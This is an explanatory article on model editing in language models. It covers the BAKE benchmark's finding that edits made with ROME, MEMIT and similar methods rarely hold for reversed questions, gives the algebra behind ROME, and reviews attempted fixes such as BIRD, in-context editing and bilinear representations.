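# The BAKE benchmark and the failure of edited facts to hold in reverse

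## How a fact is edited, and why direction matters

Model editing changes one fact in a trained language model without retraining the model. In October 2023, Jun-Yu Ma and colleagues found that such changes almost never hold in reverse. After they edited Meta's open model LLaMA-2 with a method called ROME, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 99.70% of questions that ran in the direction of the edit, but on only 0.26% of questions that ran the other way. Both figures come from the first version of their paper, *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*. A revised journal version by Xu, Ma and colleagues came out in 2026 as *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*.

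People edit models because the facts in them go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive. Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Paris, capital of, France). An edit replaces the object o with a new one, o*, as in (Paris, capital of, England). Test edits are usually false on purpose, so that a model that answers "England" must have got the answer from the edit. A forward question gives the subject and asks for the object, as in "Which country is Paris the capital of?" A reverse question gives the new object and asks for the subject, as in "What is the capital of England?" A model that had learned the edit as a fact about the world would answer "Paris".

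Before 2023, researchers mostly judged an edit by three tests. Efficacy is whether the edited model gives the new object in answer to the prompt that defined the edit. Generalization is whether it still does so when the prompt is reworded. Locality, or specificity, is whether answers to other questions stay the same, such as which country the Palace of Versailles is in. The scoring varies. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, counted an edit as effective if the new object became more probable than the old one, while the 2026 version of Xu and colleagues' paper requires the new object to be the model's top answer.

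ROME did well on these tests. In the first version of their paper, Meng and colleagues made 7,500 test edits to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported 99.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for paraphrases and 74.1% for neighbouring facts, on which the unedited model scored 78.1%. But a paraphrase still gives the subject and leaves the model to supply the object, so an edit can pass all three tests without being tested in reverse.

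### The reversal curse

A result from the month before gave a reason to ask a reversed question. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not thereby learn to answer "B is A". The researchers had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*, so that the tested models could not have seen the facts before. In one set of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another set of 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sentences (that is, continued its training on them) and questioned it in wordings it had not been trained on.

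The largest GPT-3 answered 96.7% of questions correctly when the description came first in both the training sentence and the question, but only 0.1% when the question reversed the order. For facts with the name first, the figures were 50.0% and 0.0%. The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Because a score of zero could still hide partial learning, Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference over twelve training runs at four model sizes. Reversed questions still failed with a larger dataset, with other training settings and with Llama-1, a model from another family.

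Their test on real people is weaker evidence. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. They then asked it to name the celebrity child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs. It did so for only 33% of the parents, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained, and its later training may have taught it to withhold information about individuals. Llama-1 models without such later training showed a similar gap.

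The reversal curse concerns what a model learns from training. If "A is B" is in the prompt, GPT-4 can infer "B is A". Berglund and colleagues suggest a possible cause. Training on "A is B" adjusts the model to make B more likely after A, and this adjustment doesn't depend on whether the model will later have to predict A from B. A later remedy is consistent with this explanation. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and similar units kept whole. The models did far better on reversal tasks, but the method adds the missing direction to the training data rather than getting the model to infer it.

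### How ROME makes an edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) computes a change to a single matrix inside the model, without training on sentences. GPT-2 and LLaMA are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector.

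ROME is a locate-and-edit method. To locate a fact, Meng and colleagues use causal tracing, which runs the same factual prompt through the model several times. On a normal run, GPT-2 XL gave the correct object an average probability of 27.0% over 1,000 prompts. They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and the average fell to 8.47%. Next, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector at a time to its value from the normal run, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of 48, raised the average to 15.0%. Vectors at the very end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. Restoring only MLP outputs, ten layers at a time, was again most effective at the last token of the subject. They concluded that MLP layers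 in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's properties as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Later work questioned this interpretation.

The edit treats one of these MLP layers as a memory. The first of the layer's two matrices, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector, the key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the layer's output, the value. To write a fact into the model, the edit changes W so that a chosen key, k*, returns a chosen value, v*, while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

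The key k* represents the subject. To get it, Meng and colleagues put short random texts in front of the subject's name, run them through the model, and average the keys at the last token of the name. To find the value v*, they keep the model's weights fixed, replace the layer's output at that last token with a trial vector, and optimise the vector until the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "England". A penalty term discourages vectors that change how the model completes "Paris is a", so that the model still describes Paris as a city.

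The key and the value both depend on the direction of the fact. The key comes from the subject, and the value is chosen to make the model produce the object after the subject. Neither choice uses the reverse question, "What is the capital of England?"

The rest is algebra. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the keys that the layer already holds, and V the matrix of their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left W as the matrix that minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². They look for the matrix Ŵ that minimises the same error under the condition that Ŵk* = v*. The solution is:

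Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C = KKᵀ describes how the existing keys are spread out. Nobody can list the keys the model stored in training, so the researchers estimate C by running Wikipedia text through the layer. The vector Λ is the gap between the value they want, v*, and the value the layer now gives, Wk*, divided by a single number. The change to W is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the edit works.

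### Which prompts the edit affects

A case in two dimensions shows what such an edit leaves alone. Let C and W both be the identity matrix, so that the layer at first returns every key unchanged. Let k* = (1, 0) be the key for Paris and v* = (0, 1) the value that the edit should produce. Then:

- The gap is v* − Wk* = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The divisor is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1).
- The change to W is Λk*ᵀ, which has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
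- The new matrix is Ŵ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The layer now returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), as intended. It still returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1), which might stand for England, as it did before the edit. A key between them, such as (0.6, 0.8), used to return itself and now returns (0, 1.4). That is a shift of (−0.6, 0.6), or 0.6 times the change for (1, 0).

The same holds in any number of dimensions. For an arbitrary key k′, the difference between the new output and the old one is:

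Ŵk′ − Wk′ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk′

The scalar factor (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk′ measures how much k′ overlaps with k*, with C⁻¹ giving less weight to directions that many keys share. The output moves by the full gap when k′ equals k* and stays the same when the overlap is zero. So an edit changes the layer's response to a prompt only to the extent that the prompt produces a key that overlaps with the subject's.

This explains why ROME passes the usual tests. A paraphrase contains the word "Paris" and produces a key close to k*, while a question about Berlin produces a key with little overlap. But "What is the capital of England?" does not contain "Paris" either, so the edited layer processes it much like the question about Berlin. The edit therefore fails in reverse for the same reason that it leaves other subjects alone. Even if a reverse prompt did overlap with k*, the layer would add a vector chosen to make "England"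 more likely, which would help little because the answer should be "Paris".

The rule is exact only for the edited layer. Later layers transform its output nonlinearly, and keys in a real model usually overlap at least slightly, so the algebra alone cannot give a figure like 0.26%. The rule also doesn't cover every reverse question equally. For example, "Is Paris the capital of England?" names the subject, so it does produce a key close to k*.

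Hand tests that predate BAKE, Ma and colleagues' benchmark, fit the rule well. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes trials of ROME, mostly on GPT-2, including the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model gave directions past the Colosseum. But it completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", as though it had not been edited. It also still completed the matching sentence about Paris with "Eiffel Tower". In one case, the edit took effect once the model had produced that name itself, and it went on to say that the tower was in Rome.

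Some of these trials did not involve reversal. After an edit that made French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos, the model answered French whenever the prompt used his name, but Spanish when it used "the founder of Amazon". An edit to "cheese" did not affect "fromage", but it shifted the model's probabilities for cheddar and other cheeses, as one would expect if their keys partly overlap. The trials used only a handful of prompts, and according to the post, the results vary with the wording. Still, they suggest that an edit depends on the subject's name and tends not to take effect when a prompt refers to the same thing in another way. The failure on reverse questions would be one case of this.

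### What the inventors of the methods had said

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT, which spreads the change over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J) instead of one. MEMIT also replaces the exact condition Ŵk* = v* with a least-squares fit that balances the new facts against the old ones. It still takes its keys from the last token of each subject, so its edits should be just as one-directional.

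In the January 2023 version of the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues write that the associations they edit "are directional" and that changing both directions takes two edits. Their MEMIT paper, from October 2022, limits its scope to directional relations and explains that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" needs separate treatment from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Berglund and colleagues cited the remark about ROME as circumstantial evidence for the reversal curse. The failure was therefore known when Ma and colleagues began their work, but nobody had measured it across many facts, models and editing methods. This was because the tests in the ROME and MEMIT papers covered the edited prompt, its paraphrases, neighbouring facts and the quality of the generated text, but included no reverse questions.

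## What counts as a reversible edit, and what BAKE found

An edit that replaces (s, r, o) with (s, r, o*) is reversible if the edited model also answers s when asked about o*. Ma and colleagues called this property reversibility in 2023, and Xu and colleagues call it reverse generalization in the 2026 version. In the Paris example, s is "Paris" and o* is "England". The unedited model links England to London, so London is the rival subject, s*.

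### Which facts have an answer in reverse

Some relations have a single right answer in reverse and others have many. Ma and colleagues sort them into four classes:

- **One-to-one:** a country has one capital, and a capital belongs to one country.
- **One-to-many:** Apple developed many products, but the iPhone has one developer.
- **Many-to-one:** *The Trial* has one author, but Kafka also wrote other books.
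- **Many-to-many:** an actor appears in many films, and a film has many actors.

Which questions are fair to use in a test depends on the class of the relation. "Who developed the iPhone?" has one answer, but "What did Kafka write?" has several, so a model that answers "*The Castle*" is right even if the edit concerned another book. For many-to-one and many-to-many relations, the researchers therefore ask only yes-or-no questions that name both the subject and the object.

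BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing) has two datasets. By the count in the 2026 version, BAKE-Q&J contains 4,694 edits over 25 one-to-one and one-to-many relations, and each edit has one open and one yes-or-no reverse question. BAKE-J contains 3,184 edits over 20 many-to-one and many-to-many relations, with only yes-or-no questions. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, and ChatGPT wrote the sentence templates for each relation and its inverse.

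To make an edit, the researchers draw two facts with the same relation, such as (Paris, capital of, France) and (London, capital of, England), and give the first subject the second fact's object. The Paris item then has these parts:

- The edit prompt is "Paris is the capital of", and the answer should change from "France" to "England".
- One paraphrase is "Paris is the political center of which country?"
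- The locality prompt is "Palace of Versailles is located in", and the answer should stay "France".
- The open reverse question is "What is the capital of England?", and the answer should change from "London" to "Paris".
- The yes-or-no question is "Whether the capital of England is Paris?", and the answer should change from "no" to "yes".

The researchers keep an edit only if the unedited model answers the reverse question with the rival subject, London, rather than Paris. This ensures that the model knows the old fact and does not already hold the new one. Every unedited model therefore scores zero on the reverse questions.

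### How BAKE scores an edit

The Reverse-QA Score (RQS) is the share of open reverse questions that the edited model passes. In 2023, it passed if it gave the subject a higher probability than the rival subject:

P(s | question) > P(s* | question)

On the Paris item, "Paris" only had to be more probable than "London", even if some third city was more probable than both. The Reverse-Judgment Score (RJS) is the share of yes-or-no questions on which "yes" is more probable than "no".

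The 2026 version defines RQS as an argmax, so "Paris" must be the model's top answer. As written, this is a stricter test, but the scores barely changed. ROME's RQS went from 0.26% in 2023 to 0.32% in 2026 on LLaMA-2, and from 2.80% to 2.76% on GPT-J.

Ma and colleagues also combine the results into one overall score. They average RQS and RJS, then take the harmonic mean of that average and the scores for efficacy, generalization and locality. For ROME on LLaMA-2 in the 2023 version, the average of RQS and RJS is (0.26 + 40.78)/2 = 20.52, and the overall score is:

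S = 4 / (1/99.70 + 1/94.74 + 1/66.30 + 1/20.52) = 47.39

An ordinary average of the four numbers would be 70.3. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the weakest result, but the overall score still doesn't show how poor the results on the open questions were. S would still be 47.2 if RQS fell to zero, whereas it would be about 1.0 if RQS alone were the fourth term. RQS and RJS are more informative when read separately.

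### Results for methods that change weights

The 2023 version compares ROME and MEMIT with two gradient-based methods, FT and MEND. FT fine-tunes one layer on the new fact and limits how far the weights can move. MEND uses a second network to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a weight update. The researchers trained that network on part of BAKE, according to the code repository for *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*. These are the 2023 results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, in per cent. All columns except the last are for BAKE-Q&J.

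| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | RQS | RJS | RJS on BAKE-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.94 | 17.09 | 83.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FT | 97.72 | 91.37 | 32.66 | 0.21 | 8.18 | 14.50 |
| MEND | 91.10 | 70.27 | 40.89 | 0.48 | 9.81 | 3.71 |
| MEMIT | 99.85 | 96.92 | 61.33 | 0.14 | 30.10 | 36.73 |
| ROME | 99.70 | 94.74 | 66.30 | 0.26 | 40.78 | 42.55 |

All four methods succeeded on more than 90% of edits in the forward direction and failed on more than 99% of the open reverse questions. The other models tested in 2023 were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-1. The highest RQS on any model was 3.44%, for ROME on GPT-2 XL, the smallest model. Larger models did better on the forward tests but not on the open reverse questions.

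Edits made with newer methods still often fail to hold in reverse. The 2026 version adds AlphaEdit, which restricts weight changes to directions that barely affect what the model already stores. On LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, AlphaEdit scored 98.45% on efficacy but only 0.88% on RQS and 30.24% on RJS. AlphaEdit protects old facts better, but it is not designed to make new facts hold in reverse.

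Xu and colleagues also extended their tests to Qwen-3 8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, and to 902 concept-level edits, which change the definition of a category instead of a fact about one entity. They conclude that concept-level reversal probably requires a method that explicitly models contrasts and relations between concepts, and that changing weights directly will not be enough.

An edit could score near zero and still make "Paris" much more likely as the capital of England, as long as "London" remained more likely. To check this, Ma and colleagues compared the average log probabilities of both answers before and after editing LLaMA-2. None of the methods in the table made the desired answer more likely, and some made it less likely. The old answer stayed about as likely as before. In the first version of the paper, the desired answer's probability was on average 34.00 percentage points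 below the old answer's before the ROME edits and 33.86 points below it afterward. The edits therefore had almost no effect in reverse, as one would expect if the edited layer responds only to keys that overlap with the subject's.

### Why yes-or-no questions go better

ROME passed 40.78% of the yes-or-no questions but only 0.26% of the open ones, although both are meant to test the same thing. The key-overlap rule suggests that this is because only the yes-or-no question contains "Paris", so only that question makes the edited layer return the new value. That value leads the model to associate Paris with England, which should help it answer "yes".

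This explanation is an inference. The rule cannot predict how often the association will carry over, because ROME's edit optimised the value vector to produce "England", not "yes". The rule also doesn't explain why RJS is much lower for FT and MEND, even though their questions name the subject too. Ma and colleagues attribute that difference to a "myopic nature" of gradient updates, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

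If the explanation is right for ROME and MEMIT, RJS is a weak test of reversal. A model could use the forward edit to answer a question that names both Paris and England, even if it couldn't recall Paris when given only England. BAKE-J has only this kind of reverse question, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a model can recall the subject.

### Portability and multi-hop questions

Researchers already had other ways to test whether an edit has the right consequences. Ma and colleagues use "portability" to mean the share of questions on which the model combines the new fact with one it already knew. After the Paris edit, one such question could be "What language do people speak in the country whose capital is Paris?", and the answer would be "English". Multi-hop questions follow a chain of facts, for instance from *The Trial* to its author, Kafka, and then to his birthplace, Prague.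 A reverse question involves only the edited fact, but gives the object and asks for the subject.

The 2023 version compares the three kinds of test on GPT-J, in per cent:

| Method | RQS | RJS | Multi-hop | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 2.80 | 33.89 | 18.1 | 46.49 |
| MEMIT | 0.16 | 13.47 | 12.3 | 47.45 |
| MEND | 0.87 | 0.35 | 11.5 | 0.00 |
| FT | 0.68 | 6.90 | 1.9 | 6.29 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that reversibility is a harder test than portability or multi-hop reasoning. The gap is large for ROME and MEMIT on open questions. But the portability and multi-hop figures come from earlier publications that used different facts and scoring, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

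The terms also overlap. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) counts a reversed relation as one kind of portability. So does *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the portability metric. In the final version, Yao, Wang and colleagues include a reversed-relation test and conclude from it that most methods mainly edit one direction. Xu and colleagues' claim that their own study is the first attempt to explore editing in both directions needs qualifying.

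On reversed relations in GPT-J, Yao and colleagues reported scores of 46.42% for ROME and 47.67% for MEMIT, while Ma and colleagues reported 2.80% and 0.16%. The tests differ in several ways. Yao and colleagues built theirs on ZsRE, an older set of factual questions, and scored the model's top prediction. BAKE uses Wikidata facts and keeps only edits for which the model initially gives the rival subject. It is unclear how much of the gap these differences explain. In both papers, edits hold less well in reverse than forwards, but the near-total failure was measured on BAKE's items, and edits may fail less often on other reversed questions.

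### What the scores can hide

Because of BAKE's filter, the unedited model prefers "London" to "Paris" on every such item, so RQS starts at zero and an edit can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Anything that disturbs the model's preferences therefore looks like an improvement. A model that chose between the two names at random would score 50%.

This problem occurs with Knowledge Neurons (KN), a method that looks for individual neurons that seem to hold a fact and changes them. In the 2023 version, KN had an RQS of 41.08% on GPT-J, far above every other method, but its efficacy was only 38.99%, compared with 22.92% for the unedited model. KN therefore raised the new subject above its rival in reverse more often than it got the edit itself to work. In tests by Yao and colleagues, also on GPT-J, KN produced the new answer for just 1.66% of edits from CounterFact, the dataset that came with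 ROME.

On LLaMA-2, KN lowered the log probability of the desired answer, but it lowered that of the old answer by more, so the margin between them shrank. This looks like damage to the model's knowledge of capitals, companies and so on, rather than a new fact learned in both directions. Yet KN's overall score on GPT-J was 41.77, almost the same as ROME's 42.53. The 2026 version leaves KN out.

For the other methods, this bias strengthens the main finding. It can only push RQS up, and their scores were still close to zero.

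A further weakness of RJS is that the desired answer to every yes-or-no question in BAKE is "yes", while the unedited model answers "no" to all of them. An edit that made the model more inclined to say "yes" in general would raise RJS without teaching it anything about Paris. No version of the benchmark includes control questions such as "Is Berlin the capital of England?", to which the answer should remain "no". The low scores of FT and MEND show that editing does not always push a model towards "yes". But ROME's edits do change unrelated answers, since locality on LLaMA-2 fell from 83.35% to 66.30%, so some of ROME's 40.78% score could come from a general shift towards "yes".

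### Should London give way?

The standard itself is also open to objection. The edit specifies that Paris is the capital of England but not that London has stopped being the capital, so "London" arguably shouldn't count as a wrong answer.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues generalize this kind of objection in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. If the new information contradicts old beliefs, the agent has to give some of them up. A classical theory recommends dropping those with the least explanatory power and informational value, but philosophers have not agreed on a rule for identifying them.

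New information often doesn't determine what an agent should conclude. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. The right conclusion also depends on the agent's background beliefs, which differ between models and which tests of editing have mostly ignored. A person who heard that the Space Needle is in London could ask who said so and what they meant, but an editing method usually gets only a prompt and a new answer, without that context. After the Paris edit, a model might likewise infer that England had moved its capital, or that it now had two.

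There is a good reply for relations with a unique inverse. If a country has exactly one capital, and the capital of England is Paris, then it is not London, even if the edit never mentions London. This is why it matters that BAKE asks open questions only for one-to-one and one-to-many relations. A model could still consistently give London as a capital of England if it gave up uniqueness, but that would mean revising a general belief about countries to keep a single fact about London.

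This reply holds only if the relations are classified correctly, and some have exceptions. South Africa has three capitals, and many products have more than one developer. In one BAKE item, the edit makes Norodom Sihanouk of Cambodia the spouse of Hazel Hawke, the first wife of the Australian prime minister Bob Hawke, and the model is then asked whose spouse Sihanouk is. Sihanouk married several times, so naming one of his actual wives would be defensible.

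The uniqueness objection can explain why an edited model still answers "London", but two of the results hold up even without uniqueness. A model that treated both cities as capitals of England should still answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is one of them, yet LLaMA-2 edited with ROME did so less than half the time. Such a model should also assign "Paris" a higher probability than it did before the edit, but the log probabilities show no such rise.

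Hase and colleagues also tested editing in a setting where the correct revision is known. They generated noisy sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from those values, so edits failed to spread properly even when it was clear what should follow from them.

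## Attempts to make an edit hold in both directions

To try to repair the failure they had measured, Ma and colleagues proposed BIRD (Bidirectionally Inversible Relationship moDeling) in the 2023 and 2024 versions of their paper. BIRD changes the weights in the same way as ROME but chooses the new value v* differently.

### How BIRD chooses the new value

BIRD adds four terms to the loss, L, that ROME minimises to find v*. They rest on an old idea about word vectors, that a relation acts as a fixed step from one vector to another. If s, r and o are the vectors for a subject, relation and object, a fact should satisfy s + r ≈ o. The inverse relation ("has the capital") has its own vector, r⁻¹, and should satisfy o + r⁻¹ ≈ s. Each added term is a distance:

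- L1 is the distance between s + r and the new object, o*.
- L2 is the distance between o* + r⁻¹ and s.
- L3 is the distance between s + r and the old object, o.
- L4 is the distance between o + r⁻¹ and s.

BIRD then minimises:

L + α[L1 + L2 − β(L3 + L4)]

This moves the vector for Paris closer to where a capital of England should be and further from where a capital of France should be. The constant α weights the four terms relative to L, and at α = 0 BIRD is the same as ROME. The constant β sets how strongly the old object pushes the subject away. It cannot be large, because above 1 the four terms together would keep falling as s moved further from all the other vectors.

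The model's weights stay fixed while the method searches for v*, so the vectors for England, France and the two relations stay fixed too, and only s, the vector for Paris, can change. L1 is smallest when s = o* − r, and L2 is smallest when s = o* + r⁻¹. In one dimension, with o* = 5, r = 2 and r⁻¹ = −1, L1 is smallest at s = 3 and L2 at s = 4. If the inverse relation were exactly the opposite step, so that r⁻¹ = −r, the two points would be the same and L2 would add nothing. L2 can only adjust the vector for Paris, so it doesn't change how the model processes "England", even though it is written as a condition on the reverse direction.

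The assumption s + r ≈ o also suits some relations better than others. Apple developed both the iPhone and the iPad, so the two products would need nearly the same vector. Marriage is its own inverse, so s + r = o and o + r = s would both have to hold. That is possible only if r = 0, which would give both spouses the same vector. BAKE includes both relations.

### What BIRD achieved

In their abstract, Ma and colleagues report that BIRD improves four language models on both question answering and judgment. The results support this only for judgment. RJS rose by between 1 and 2.5 points over ROME on BAKE-Q&J, for example from 40.78% to 42.72% on LLaMA-2. RQS, the score for open reverse questions, hardly changed. These are the figures in the October 2024 version, in per cent:

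| Model | RQS with ROME | RQS with BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3.44 | 2.91 |
| GPT-J | 2.80 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

BIRD did worse than ROME on two models and slightly better on the other two, LLaMA-2 and GPT-J. If the test set had about as many open questions as the 2026 one (4,694), BIRD answered only one more correctly than ROME on LLaMA-2 and about five more on GPT-J. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that performance on these questions remains poor.

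The key-overlap rule may explain why BIRD improved RJS but not RQS. BIRD looks for a better value but still stores it under the key for Paris, which an open reverse question barely triggers, so only questions that name Paris can benefit. Forward questions also name Paris, and BIRD scored 96.20% on paraphrases for LLaMA-2, compared with 94.74% for ROME. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the whole pattern of results.

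The 2026 version drops BIRD except for a line on computing time in an appendix, where Xu and colleagues say that 1,000 edits to LLaMA-2 take about 8 hours with BIRD and about 6 with ROME. In the main text they turn to a method that doesn't edit the weights.

### Putting the new fact in the prompt

In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt with each question. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced IKE, the version that Xu and colleagues tested. Its prompt also contains worked examples that show the model how to treat new facts. "Copy" examples restate a new fact, "update" examples ask about it in other words, and "retain" examples give a neighbouring fact that should stay the same. In the original experiments, each prompt had 32 examples, chosen for their similarity to the edit.

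IKE did far better in reverse than any other method. The next best was WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory beside the model's own weights. These are the 2026 results on BAKE-Q&J, in per cent:

| Model | RQS, IKE | RQS, WISE | RJS, IKE | RJS, WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38.14 | 5.12 | 68.94 | 37.34 |
| GPT-J | 35.83 | 4.72 | 67.54 | 34.83 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 45.79 | 3.12 | 76.45 | 43.87 |
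| LLaMA-2 13B | 53.96 | 2.99 | 75.17 | 44.63 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 51.78 | 4.08 | 76.83 | 41.22 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 48.17 | 8.96 | 74.21 | 42.03 |

WISE's low scores show that leaving the original weights alone is not enough. IKE differs in that the model can read the new fact while it answers. When the prompt contains "Paris is the capital of England", the model's attention can find "England" and pick up "Paris" from the words around it, just as it could go from "Paris" to "England". By contrast, the model can reach a fact stored by ROME only through the subject's key. Berglund and colleagues had found the same contrast in GPT-4, which reversed facts in its prompt but not facts from its training.

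None of the three types of example in IKE's prompts, as Zheng and colleagues describe them, shows an edited fact in reverse. Examples that did could have taught the model to reverse facts, which would make IKE's scores less surprising. If Xu and colleagues' prompts followed the same scheme, the models reversed the edited facts without an example to follow.

They still failed on about half of the open questions, although IKE's efficacy on LLaMA-3 was 97.99%. Xu and colleagues sorted LLaMA-3's answers to the first 1,000 open questions and found that in most of the errors, the model gave the old answer. For example, after an edit that made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love", the model still named Ed Cobb, who really wrote it. A smaller group of answers had nothing to do with the question. The log probabilities are consistent with the model's use of old answers, because IKE made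 the desired answer more likely but left the old one about as likely as before, so the two compete.

The "retain" examples may contribute to these errors. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many unhelpful "retain" examples can make a model revert to its outdated stored knowledge. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this happened on BAKE.

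Xu and colleagues tested whether context helps models whose weights they had already edited. On LLaMA-3, adding relevant examples to the prompt greatly improved the reverse scores of ROME and MEMIT, but both still did worse than IKE alone. The researchers suggest that changing the weights damages the model's ability to use its context, and they conclude that combining the two kinds of editing is a promising direction. Their comparison gives little support for using the combination to fix reversal, since the weight edits appear to have made the answers worse than they would have been with context alone.

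An IKE edit also lasts only while the fact is in the prompt, and a prompt has room for a limited number of facts. Anyone with thousands of edits would need a search system to find the right one for each question. That system might find the sentence "Paris is the capital of England" from a question about either place, because the sentence contains both names.

### Models that store relations in a reversible form

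BIRD assumes that a model represents a relation as a step from one vector to another. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption against an alternative in small models trained from scratch.

The training data described 1,000 invented families of ten people each, in short sentences such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". For half of the families, the data covered eight relations, from husband and wife to brother and sister. For the other half, the researchers left out every "father" and "mother" fact, so a model could only infer these from other facts, such as who was whose son. They trained 27 models of about 206 million parameters, varying the random seed and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation. Every model learned its training facts perfectly.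 With weight decay below 1.0, the models did poorly on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some models still failed, but others got nearly all of the missing facts right.

To see what the successful models had learned, Kim and colleagues took the vectors for pairs of people at each layer and tried to predict who was related to whom. One test used the translation assumption, s + r ≈ o. Another used a bilinear score, in which each relation is a matrix M that takes in both vectors:

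f(s, o) = sᵀMo

A bilinear score makes a relation easy to reverse, because sᵀMo and oᵀMᵀs are the same number. If M represents "husband", its transpose Mᵀ represents "wife", so the model doesn't need to learn the inverse separately.

In a model that had overcome the reversal curse, the bilinear test reached more than 95% accuracy in the middle layers (6 to 9). As the algebra requires, the transpose of the "husband" matrix identified wives, and the product of the "husband" and "mother" matrices identified fathers. The translation test worked only for husband and wife, and its accuracy stayed near or below the one-third expected from guessing within the right family. In a model that had not overcome the curse, no test did well.

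Kim and colleagues then made 50 edits per model, each giving a woman a new husband, by plain fine-tuning of one layer on the forward fact alone. Nearly all edits succeeded in the forward direction, both in models with the reversal curse and in models without it. But the change reliably spread to the facts that follow from it, such as who the new husband's wife is and who the children's father is, only in the models without the curse. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear test predicted how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear structure was clearest.

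This suggests that BIRD lacked a suitable model to work on. An ordinary editing method was enough when the model already represented relations reversibly. BIRD instead tried to impose a relation on a single vector after training. BIRD may also have used the wrong geometry, although Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found translation-like steps in pretrained language models.

This experiment differs greatly from editing LLaMA-2, however. The data were clean and contained many examples of facts in both directions, and Kim and colleagues did not check whether large pretrained models have a bilinear structure. Their measure of how edits spread averages the reversed fact with other consequences, so it cannot be compared directly with RQS. All members of a family also share their last two names, so a question about the new husband contains some of the same words as the edited sentence about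 his wife, an overlap that BAKE's open questions lack. The shared names alone cannot explain the result, because the models with the reversal curse had them too and still failed.

### Writing the reversed fact into the weights

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (October 2026) took a more direct approach, storing the new fact under keys from both its subject and its object. They worked with masked diffusion language models, which are trained to fill in words hidden at random places in a text. These models use the words on both sides of a gap, while GPT and LLaMA models use only the words before it.

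Guo and colleagues first traced how these models recall a fact, using a version of causal tracing that hides words instead of adding noise. In LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer adds the wording of the relation to the vector of whichever entity is visible, and the next eight MLP layers look up the fact from the result. Restoring these parts at the subject's position brought back about 94% of the lost probability. When the researchers hid the subject and left the object visible, the object's position played the same role, so the object can also act as a key in these models.

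Their method, Multi-View Edit, starts from one sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of England", and hides different parts of it:

- In the forward views it hides "England", takes the key at "Paris", and finds a value that makes the model fill in "England".
- In the reverse views it hides "Paris", takes the key at "England", and finds a value that makes the model fill in "Paris".
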